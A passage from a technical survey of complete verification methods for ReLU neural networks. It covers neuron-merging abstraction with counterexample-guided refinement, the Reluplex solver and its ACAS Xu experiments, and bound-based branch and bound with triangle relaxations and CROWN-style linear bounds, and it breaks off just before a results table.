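Neurons a and b differ in both the sign of their outgoing weights and whether they raise or lower the output. In larger networks, many neurons fit no class because they have outgoing weights of both signs or can both raise and lower the output. The method replaces each of these neurons with up to four copies, which keep all the original's incoming weights but only the outgoing weights that fit their class. This doesn't change the network's output, but it can make the network four times as large before any merging begins.

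An example from Cohen and colleagues shows a valid merge. The network has one input x between 20 and 21 and computes

y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x)

Both hidden neurons have positive outgoing weights, and raising either one raises y. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 7:

y′ = 7·ReLU(10x)

For inputs in this range, y = 34x and y′ = 70x. Using the larger incoming weight keeps the merged neuron's value at least as high as either original neuron's, provided the incoming values are not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, and a network's inputs can be shifted to start at zero. For neurons that lower the output, the rule uses the smaller incoming weight. Repeated merging leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

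An UNSAT answer for the merged network is then a proof about the original. (A certificate for that proof also has to cover the merging, the subject of *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).)

### Using a spurious candidate to undo a merge

If the merged network gives a spurious candidate, the verifier splits a merged neuron and tries again. In NEVER, a spurious candidate only triggers the next round, which shrinks the boxes everywhere. Elboher and colleagues also use the candidate to choose which neuron to split. Using spurious counterexamples to guide refinement is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, the automated analysis of hardware and software designs.

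The verifier runs the original and simplified networks on the false counterexample to find the original neuron that merging distorted most. For each original neuron and each of its incoming weights, it multiplies the difference between that weight and the merged neuron's weight by the difference between the two neurons' values. It then separates the neuron with the largest product from its group.

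Elboher and colleagues give an example with three merged neurons and the spurious candidate (1, 0). The first input's weights into the three neurons are 1, 4 and 2, and its weight into the merged neuron is 4. On this candidate, each neuron's value equals its weight from the first input. For each original neuron, the verifier multiplies the difference in weight from the merged neuron by the difference in value. The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the verifier separates the first neuron. The second input's weights do not change this choice. The verifier may need several splits to eliminate the candidate.

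Unlike the rounds in NEVER, these rounds must end, because the verifier has only finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case, it undoes them all and solves the original query, provided the underlying solver is complete.

### Gains and losses against the same solver

Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou, a complete verifier, and compared the combination with Marabou alone on the collision-avoidance networks, allowing 20 hours per query. They first tried two starting points, one merged as far as possible and the other merged only until the network broke the property on a sample input. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, although they had expected the more careful method to do better.

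On 90 queries about the networks' turning advice, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without it. Among the queries that both versions solved, the median time was about 17 minutes with merging and almost 18 hours without it. The merged networks that settled the queries had 385 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original networks, so the speedup did not come from a lower neuron count. Copying had first expanded the 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200, and merging only partly reversed this. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the merged networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

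On 900 robustness queries, merging cut Marabou's median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks averaged only 104 neurons. However, Marabou solved 893 of the queries without merging and only 805 with it. The medians cover only the 805 queries that both versions solved, so they exclude the 88 that Marabou solved only without merging.

### When refinement rebuilds the network

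Merging can add more work than it saves, even in the two-neuron example. Suppose the query is y > 800. The original output never exceeds 34 × 21 = 714, so the query is UNSAT. The merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, where the original outputs 680, so x = 20 is a spurious candidate. The only possible refinement restores the original network, so the verifier solves two queries instead of one.

In a large network, this refinement can take many rounds, and the queries can grow until they are nearly as hard as the original. Each round also starts from scratch. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, proposed reusing some of the earlier work. When the solver finds that parts of the search contain no solution in a merged network, it can use that result to rule out parts of the search in the refined network. This requires changing the solver,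 whereas plain merging works with any complete verifier.

Cohen and colleagues instead tried to avoid spurious candidates by raising the threshold in the query. If merging raises the output by at least d on every input, the merged output only has to stay at or below c + d. To find a safe value for d, they compute a lower bound L on the merged output and an upper bound U on the original output, and use L − U if it is positive. In the example, d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the new query is y′ > 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the query is UNSAT in the first round.

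They compared this method with merging alone on robustness queries, allowing two hours per query for the collision-avoidance networks and three days for three networks that classify handwritten digits. The numbers of queries finished were:

| Networks | Merging alone | With raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 397 | 851 |
| Digits, first network | 396 | 576 |
| Digits, second network | 230 | 718 |
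| Digits, third network | 595 | 529 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 |

Among the queries that both methods finished, the raised threshold led to fewer refinement steps in 469 cases and more in 80. Nearly all of those 80 were collision-avoidance queries. Merging alone was also faster on 272 collision-avoidance queries and slower on 115.

A larger problem is that a raised threshold cannot prove anything new by itself. The merged output is at least L everywhere, so the query y′ > c + L − U can be UNSAT only if L ≤ c + L − U, which means U ≤ c. Since U is an upper bound on the original network's output, U ≤ c already proves the property. In the example, the bound of 714 is below 800, so the verifier could have stopped before calling the solver.

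The raised threshold may also help in other ways, for example by leading the solver to real counterexamples or better refinements. Because the totals combine SAT and UNSAT answers, we cannot tell how many of the extra queries the bounds alone could have settled. The quality of the bounds mattered, since with the crudest of three methods for computing them, the solver finished 397 collision-avoidance queries with the raised threshold, no more than with merging alone. Cohen and colleagues also did not run Marabou without merging, so we cannot tell from their results whether the combined method avoids the losses that Elboher and colleagues had found on robustness queries.

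*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extended the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. Leading complete verifiers usually keep every neuron and relax individual ReLUs instead. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples in that kind of verifier to help choose which ReLU to split.

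## Reluplex: repairing or ruling out candidate solutions, 2017

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, keeps every neuron of the network but postpones the ReLU constraints. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then checks which ReLU constraints those values violate and changes the values to fix the violations. It splits the query into cases only when repairs to the same ReLU keep failing.

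A general-purpose solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logic solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", with a specialized solver for a subject such as linear arithmetic. Given a ReLU network, the logic solver usually picks the phases first, and the arithmetic solver then checks the resulting linear system. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the number of these checks can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Reluplex delays the splits, and many of them turn out to be unnecessary.

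### The simplex method

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex normally finds a solution in one stage and improves it in a second. Verification requires only the first stage, which either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

The solver gives every variable a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. For each equation, it adds a helper variable with fixed bounds. The equation u = x, for example, becomes e = u − x, where both bounds of e are 0. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations but may violate some bounds. If the query requires y ≥ 0.5, y = 0 is too low.

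From then on, the solver always has one candidate solution, with a value for each variable. It moves out-of-bounds variables back within their bounds one at a time. The equations link the variables, so moving one changes others and may push them out of bounds, and the solver has to correct those too.

To keep the equations true throughout, the solver writes each one with a single variable on the left, as in e = u − x. The variables on the left are dependent (textbooks call them "basic") because their values follow from the variables on the right. All other variables are free, and the solver can change them directly.

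### Two variables for each ReLU

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the output variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input variable, just as simplex lets a variable be out of bounds. A candidate solution can therefore set the input to 0 and the output to 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0.

The solver has five main rules:

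1. Pivot: if a dependent variable is out of bounds, the solver swaps it with a free variable from the same equation. Swapping e and x in e = u − x, for example, gives x = u − e. The free variable must have slack, meaning that it can move in a direction that helps without leaving its own bounds.
2. Update: the solver changes the value of a free variable and recalculates the dependent ones.
3. Repair: if a ReLU's input and output disagree, the solver updates one of them to match the other. If the variable it wants to change is dependent, it pivots first.
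4. Split: after five repairs of the same ReLU, the solver creates two subqueries, with constraints that make the ReLU active in one and inactive in the other.
5. Failure: if a dependent variable is out of bounds and no free variable in its equation has slack, the current query or subquery is UNSAT.

Katz and colleagues' prototype corrected all out-of-bounds variables before it repaired any ReLU. It returned SAT as soon as a candidate satisfied every bound and every ReLU. After a split, it returned UNSAT only if both subqueries were UNSAT.

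*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) calls a repair a "soft correction" and the constraints added by a split "hard constraints". A later step can reverse a repair because it changes only the candidate, while a split changes the query and applies throughout the subquery. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five repairs before a split because it worked well in their experiments. *Parallelization Techniques* mentions a limit of 20 and reports that splitting sooner sometimes helps.

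### Repairs that find a solution

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with two hidden neurons:

- u = x and a = ReLU(u)
- v = −x and b = ReLU(v)
- y = a + b

The Reluplex paper states that the output of its example network always equals the input. That is true for inputs from 0 to 1, the range in the example, but the network computes the absolute value of its input, so an input of −0.3 gives an output of 0.3.

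The query asks for an input from 0 to 1 with an output from 0.5 to 1. The solver reaches an answer in five steps:

| Step | x | u | a | v | b | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ a + b |
| Raise a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a ≠ ReLU(u) |
| Raise u | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u ≠ x |
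| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | v ≠ −x |
| Lower v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Where the table shows a violated equation, such as u ≠ x, its helper variable is 0.5 instead of 0, and the solver corrects it with a pivot and an update. Raising u is the only ReLU repair. The last candidate satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 without having had to choose a phase.

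A different repair would have made no progress. When a was 0.5 and u was 0, the solver could have lowered a to match u. The output y would then have fallen back to 0, below its bound, and correcting it could have raised a to 0.5 again. Without a limit on repairs, the solver could repeat these steps forever. The prototype counts both the pivot and the update in such a repair toward its limit of five, so it would split in the third round.

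### How one failure excludes every candidate

The failure rule applies when the solver cannot correct its current candidate, but it concludes that no candidate can satisfy the query. Katz (2018) gives an example in *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* by removing the ReLUs from the same network. The output is then y = u + v = x − x, which is always 0, so the query y ≥ 0.5 has no solution.

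The three helper variables are e₁ = u − x, e₂ = v + x and e₃ = y − u − v, and each must be 0. After several pivots and updates, the solver arrives at the equation

e₂ = y − e₁ − e₃

with y = 0.5, e₁ = 0, e₃ = 0 and therefore e₂ = 0.5. To bring e₂ down to 0, it would have to lower y or raise e₁ or e₃. But y is already at its lower bound, and e₁ and e₃ are at their upper bounds. No variable has slack, so the query is UNSAT.

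Pivots only rearrange the equations, so this equation holds for every solution of the original system. Since y is at least 0.5 and e₁ and e₃ are at most 0, e₂ must be at least 0.5, which contradicts its upper bound of 0. Farkas' lemma describes this kind of contradiction.

### Refuting a query with derived bounds

With the ReLUs back in place, suppose the query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 1.5. The absolute value of such an input is at most 1, so the query is UNSAT. The linear constraints alone do not show this. They allow x = 0, u = 0, v = 0, a = 1.5, b = 0 and y = 1.5, because only the ReLU constraint links a to u.

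Reluplex can also derive new bounds from the ones it has, regardless of the current candidate. To find an upper bound for a dependent variable, it adds up the largest possible contribution of each free variable in its equation. For a positive coefficient, that is the coefficient times the variable's upper bound. For a negative coefficient, it is the coefficient times the lower bound. Lower bounds work the same way in reverse. For this query, the derivation runs as follows:

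1. x is between 0 and 1, and u = x, so u is between 0 and 1.
2. v = −x, so v is between −1 and 0.
3. u is never negative, so a = u and a is at most 1.
4. v is never positive, so b = 0.
5. y = a + b, so y is at most 1.

The query requires y to be at least 1.5, but y can be at most 1, so the solver returns UNSAT without a split.

If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the same method is no longer enough. Both u and v can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, so both ReLUs are unstable. The bounds allow a and b to reach 1 at the same time, so the upper bound on y is 2. In the network, a and b cannot both reach 1 at once, because a is positive only for positive inputs and b only for negative ones.

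A single split, on neuron a, solves the problem. If neuron a is active, then x is at least 0, so v is at most 0, b = 0 and y is at most 1. If neuron a is inactive, then a = 0 and y = b, which is also at most 1. Both subqueries contradict y ≥ 1.5. Fixing the phase of neuron a also fixes the phase of neuron b in each subquery, so the solver needs two cases instead of four.

The same effect helped Katz and colleagues on much larger networks. After the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds often fixed all the others. Simplex programs usually derive bounds sparingly because it takes time, but here eliminating ReLUs saved enough time to make up for it. The prototype derived bounds for one variable after every pivot and for all the equations once every few thousand pivots. When two bounds contradict each other, the prototype can undo the latest split, or several at once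 if the contradiction arose earlier.

Katz and colleagues describe a shortcut for ReLUs that are almost stable. If a ReLU's input is never less than −0.0001, for example, the solver can raise that bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Raising the bound only removes possible behaviors, so only a SAT answer is guaranteed to hold for the original query.

### Why repairs alone never prove UNSAT

On the query y ≥ 1.5, a solver that could pivot, update, repair and apply the failure rule, but could not derive bounds or split, would keep changing its candidate forever. The failure rule would never apply, because the linear constraints have solutions, such as the one with a = 1.5 and u = 0. The solver would never return SAT either, because none of these solutions also satisfies the ReLU constraints.

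Recording the rejected candidates would not help. A solver can check every assignment of a propositional formula, but a continuous region still contains infinitely many inputs no matter how many the solver rejects. In the small network from the first section, rejecting x = 0.8 as a solution of y ≥ 0.6 still leaves 0.79, 0.799 and so on.

A refutation therefore needs facts that hold for a whole region. Reluplex gets them from the failure rule and from derived bounds, and splits make these facts strong enough. The solver can make only finitely many splits, because each one fixes the phase of another ReLU. Once all the phases are fixed, only a linear system remains. Simplex always finishes on such a system if it chooses its pivots suitably, for example by Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable with the lowest number. Katz notes that this rule prevents cycling but is quite slow,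 and that faster rules exist.

Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound by following a true solution through the search. Pivots, updates and repairs change neither the bounds nor the set of solutions to the equations. Derived bounds never exclude a true solution, and after a split it satisfies the constraints of at least one subquery. If every subquery is UNSAT, there was no solution to begin with. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the prototype used rounded numbers.)

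Reluplex uses splits and bounds to rule out solutions, so *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes it as a form of branch and bound, a search that bounds each subquery and splits those the bounds cannot settle. Reluplex uses repairs to find solutions and to choose which ReLUs to split. Researchers are still extending the method, for example to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

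### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs and problems with whole-number variables. They used two of the collision-avoidance networks and eight queries about whether one output could reach a given value. All eight queries were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours per query.

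| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | none |
| Z3 | 0 | none |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi solved three of the eight queries, each faster than Reluplex, and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the queries that timed out were the ones that needed case splits. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and to their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex.

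The results suggest that delaying splits helps a solver find solutions, but they do not show how the solvers compare on proofs, because none of the eight queries was UNSAT. Katz and colleagues may also have put Gurobi at a disadvantage by describing each ReLU with two on-off variables, one for each phase, and inequalities that contain a very large constant M. Before it splits, Gurobi can set both variables to 0.5. If M is a million, the inequalities then allow a ReLU with input 0 to have any output up to 500,000. A smaller constant based on known bounds would exclude many of these false solutions.

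### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

The main experiment concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the correct advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were considering replacing it with neural networks because they took up less than 3 megabytes. An earlier certification method relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

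Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on many networks:

1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
2. For the same inputs, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option.
3. If the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict".
4. If the intruder is close, directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft itself, the advice is not "clear of conflict".

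| Property | Answer | Networks | Total seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT | 41 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | timed out | 4 | not given | not given |
| 2 | SAT | 35 | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 2 | UNSAT | 1 | 463 | 88,388 |
| 3 | UNSAT | 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | UNSAT | 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 |

Some UNSAT answers came faster than SAT answers. Proving property 3 took 11 minutes on average and proving property 4 took 5, while finding a counterexample to property 2 took 39. However, these properties cover very different regions. Property 3 is limited to distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, whereas property 2 allows the intruder to be in any direction.

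Properties 1 and 2 make a fairer comparison because they cover the same inputs. Proving property 1 took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, about four times as long as finding a counterexample to property 2. But the two properties place different conditions on the output, and the average for property 1 leaves out the four networks on which the solver timed out.

The single proof of property 2 reportedly took less than 8 minutes, but this figure is doubtful. It implies about 190 splits per second, while every other result implies between 2 and 5, so either the time or the number of splits may be a misprint.

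The remaining six properties each concerned one network. Reluplex proved four of them, taking 5 to 50 hours each. It timed out on property 7, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. That property covers every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet. For property 8, it found a counterexample after 11 hours, longer than two of the four proofs took.

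The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable because the property was stricter than the system required. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise something other than "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away.

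All the searches were much smaller than the worst case. On property 1, the longest chain of nested splits averaged 47, out of a possible 300. A full search to that depth would have about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) final cases. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, because bounds and failures ended most branches early.

### Larger regions take longer to prove

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They chose five inputs and asked whether the advice stays the same when each of the five input values changes by at most a given radius. Katz and colleagues reported these times in seconds:

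| Input | Radius 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 609 | SAT, 24 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 135 |
| Point 2 | UNSAT, 5 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 5,880 |
| Point 3 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 863 |
| Point 4 | UNSAT, 7 | UNSAT, 656 | SAT, 1,168 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 2 |
| Point 5 | UNSAT, 6 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

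For all five points, proofs took longer as the radius grew. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. Because the region has five dimensions, this tenfold increase in radius multiplied its volume by 100,000, while the time grew by a factor of about 2,400. A larger region gives wider bounds, which usually leave more ReLUs unstable and so require more splits.

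SAT answers show no such pattern. At point 4, the solver needed 1,168 seconds to find a counterexample within 0.05, but 2 seconds within 0.1. The larger region contains every counterexample in the smaller one and may contain many more, so the solver can find one sooner. But at point 1, the search took longer at 0.1 than at 0.05.

A counterexample within 0.05 is also a counterexample within 0.1, and a proof for 0.1 covers every smaller radius. We can therefore narrow down how far the network is robust by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a radius with a proof and one with a counterexample. For points 1 and 4, the limit lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

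A stronger property, global robustness, requires that small changes to any input in the domain never alter the output scores by more than a set amount. Checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search must cover the whole domain instead of a small region around one input. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

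## Ruling out whole regions with bounds and case splits, from 2017

Reluplex uses bounds to shorten a search through candidate solutions. Most later complete verifiers compute bounds first and split a query only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. A single bound can exclude infinitely many candidates. If a verifier proves that y ≤ B for every input in a region, and the query requires y > B, then the region contains no solution and the verifier can return UNSAT for it without trying any inputs.

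The bound must be valid, but it doesn't have to be exact. In the small network from the first section, y never exceeds 0.5. For the query y ≥ 0.6, a proven upper bound of 0.59 rules out a counterexample just as 0.5 would. A bound of 0.7 can't rule one out, even though the property holds.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. It bounds each weighted sum the same way Reluplex derives bounds from its equations. If the input to a ReLU lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

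For the small network with x from −1 to 1, the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| u = x | −1 | 1 |
| v = x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| a = ReLU(u) | 0 | 1 |
| b = ReLU(v) | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = a − 2b | −1 | 1 |

The bound y ≤ 1 combines a = 1 with b = 0. The network never produces that pair, because a is 1 only at x = 1, where b is 0.5. Interval analysis bounds each neuron separately, so it ignores that both depend on the same x. It takes little more computation than running the network, but here it cannot rule out y ≥ 0.6.

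### A triangle around each ReLU

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept the connection between neurons by replacing each unstable ReLU with linear constraints. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output h must satisfy:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle. Two of its sides are the ReLU's linear pieces, and the third is the line joining their outer ends. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between l and u. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that Reluplex used a looser relaxation, with h ≤ u in place of the third side.

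In the small network, the sloping sides are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x + 1)/4. A linear program can now find the largest y that the triangles allow. It makes a as large as possible and b as small as possible. Up to x = 0.5 it can set b = 0, so y grows as (x + 1)/2. Beyond that, b must be at least x − 0.5, and y falls. The maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0. This candidate is spurious, because the real network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. Since the maximum is 0.75, the linear program rules out y ≥ 0.8 but can't rule out y ≥ 0.6.

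Ehlers's tool, Planet, then tightens the bounds by adding the query to the linear program and computing the smallest and largest possible value of every variable. With y ≥ 0.6 added, the triangles allow x only between 0.2 and 0.6. Since x is positive throughout this range, neuron a must be active and a = x. A second linear program then limits y to at most 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6.

When this tightening is not enough, Planet uses a logic solver to choose phases one by one and checks the linear program along the way. If the program has no solution for a partial choice of phases, Planet discards every way of completing that choice.

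Ehlers used 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions to test how much the triangles contribute. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were impractically slow on the plain constraints. Adding the triangles made both much faster, and Gurobi then slightly outpaced Planet on most queries. Much of the gain therefore came from the triangles, since they helped solvers that lacked Planet's specialized search.

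Ehlers also examined a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 18 ReLUs and 48 nodes that each output the largest of 16 inputs, which gives 2²¹⁰ combinations of phases. (The paper prints 2¹⁶², but its own formula gives 2²¹⁰.) The query asked for an image whose score for the digit 2 exceeds every other score by a given lead:

| Required lead | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | SAT | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
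| 30 | SAT | 32 minutes 35 seconds |
| 35 | timed out | 4 hours |
| 50 | UNSAT | 4 minutes 41 seconds |

Ruling out a lead of 50 took about as long as finding an image with a lead of 20. The largest lead the network can produce is between 30 and 50, and the query closest to it was the hardest. *A Unified View* reports the same pattern for several verifiers: properties are easy to settle when they hold or fail by a wide margin, and much harder when the margin is small.

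### Splitting what the bounds leave open

A split also removes the spurious candidate in the small network. For the query y ≥ 0.6, fixing the phase of neuron a gives two subqueries:

- If a is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and a = 0, so y = −2b, which is at most 0.
- If a is active, then x ≥ 0 and a = x, so y = x − 2b. Since b is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5.

Both bounds are below 0.6, so the answer is UNSAT. Neuron b is still unstable in the active case, but the verifier doesn't need to split it. Intervals alone would have required another split there, because they still combine a = 1 with b = 0.

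After a split, the verifier should also recompute the bounds of the other neurons. Suppose it splits neuron b instead. If b is inactive, x is at most 0.5, but the old triangle for a still allows a = 0.75 at x = 0.5. With the new upper bound of 0.5 on the input to a, the sloping side becomes a ≤ (x + 1)/3, and y is at most 0.5. If b is active, the old triangle again allows a = 0.75, but under the new bounds a must be active too, so y = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.

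Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Take a subquery from the list, which at first contains only the original query.
2. Run the network on some of its inputs, and return SAT if one of them is a counterexample.
3. Compute a bound on the output, and discard the subquery if the bound rules out every counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the subquery and put both parts on the list.

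If the list becomes empty, the answer is UNSAT. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* fitted both Planet and Reluplex into this scheme, then tried new combinations of bounds and splits on 188 queries about the aircraft networks. Reluplex solved 79.26% of them within two hours. The best new version, BaBSB, solved 98.40% within one hour.

BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per subquery, compared with 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet. It was still faster overall because it recomputed every triangle after every split and therefore needed far fewer subqueries. It also chose each split by comparing the options using a quick, rough bound. On a sample of 20 queries, this comparison reduced the number of subqueries about tenfold.

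BaBSB splits the range of an input rather than the phase of a ReLU, which works for the aircraft networks because they have only five inputs. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so halving the range of every pixel once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ subqueries. The later *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* therefore splits ReLUs when a network has many inputs, and reports success on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed. *PREMAP* (2024), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output, also found that splitting inputs is effective when there are few of them, but that splitting ReLUs is necessary when there are many. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT follows the same rule.

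The choice of which ReLU to split affects only the running time, not the correctness of the answer, because the two phases always cover every input. Developers can therefore use any rule to choose. *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice.

### Mixed-integer encodings

A general-purpose optimizer can carry out the same search if each unstable ReLU has a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

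- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and if d = 1, they force h to equal z. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which combines ordinary variables with whole-number ones. The optimizer first allows d to be any value from 0 to 1, and this relaxation gives the triangle again. For neuron a, the last two constraints are a ≤ d and a ≤ x + 1 − d. Adding them gives 2a ≤ x + 1, which is the triangle's sloping side.

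The optimizer then splits on d. Its starting relaxation is only as tight as l and u allow. These bounds replace the very large constant M that Katz and colleagues used for Gurobi in 2017. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that placed first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, still uses this encoding for smaller networks but computes the bounds with a faster method.

### Linear bounds passed backward

Computing exact bounds with triangles takes two linear programs per neuron, and practical networks can have millions of neurons. CROWN, published in 2018, avoids linear programs by using one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. It starts from the output and works backward layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain.

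For the small network, the line above neuron a is (x + 1)/2. For the line below neuron b, any line s·v with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. The backward pass for an upper bound on y = a − 2b runs as follows:

1. The coefficient of a is positive, so the pass replaces a by its upper line.
2. The coefficient of b is negative, so the pass replaces b by its lower line, s(x − 0.5).
3. This gives y ≤ (0.5 − 2s)x + 0.5 + s.
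4. The largest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is the bound.

The quality of the bound depends on the slope:

| Slope s | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 |

CROWN chooses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The input to b ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so it chooses 0 and obtains y ≤ 1. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, repeatedly moving each one in the direction that lowers the bound. In the example, the slope moves toward 0.25 and the bound toward 0.75. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step.

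Splits need a further extension, β-CROWN. Suppose the verifier has fixed b as inactive, so that x ≤ 0.5, and has recomputed the line above a as (x + 1)/3. The backward pass still takes the worst x in the whole range from −1 to 1. At x = 1, which the split has excluded, the line reaches 0.67, too high to refute y ≥ 0.6. The remedy is to add m(0.5 − x) to the bound, where the multiplier m is at least 0. For every input in the subquery this term is zero or positive, so the bound remains valid:

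y ≤ (1/3 − m)x + 1/3 + m/2

With m = 1/3, x cancels out and the bound is 0.5. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient steps as well. (With a single input, it could simply shorten the range of x. With many inputs, fixing a phase usually restricts a weighted sum of them, and separate ranges for each input cannot express that.)

α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with branch and bound and runs them on graphics processors, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. In 2025 they added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subquery that cannot contain a solution and tightens the bounds of its neurons. In Kaulen and colleagues, they report that it reduced both problem size and running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions, which serve to prove that a controlled system is stable.

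### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

In the small network, no choice of slopes gives a bound below 0.75, because the lines can never be tighter than the triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, that a verifier that relaxes each activation function separately can do no better than the linear program with the tightest such relaxation, which for ReLU is the triangle. They also showed that applying multipliers directly to the original network, without relaxing it first, leads to the same bound.

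Planet's bound of 0.5 without a split is consistent with this result because the limit applies to a given set of bounds on each neuron's input, and Planet tightened those bounds by assuming y ≥ 0.6.

To see whether the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle programs exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They then estimated the robust error of digit classifiers, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after a permitted change to the pixels. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share, and the images that a verifier fails to prove safe give an upper limit. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

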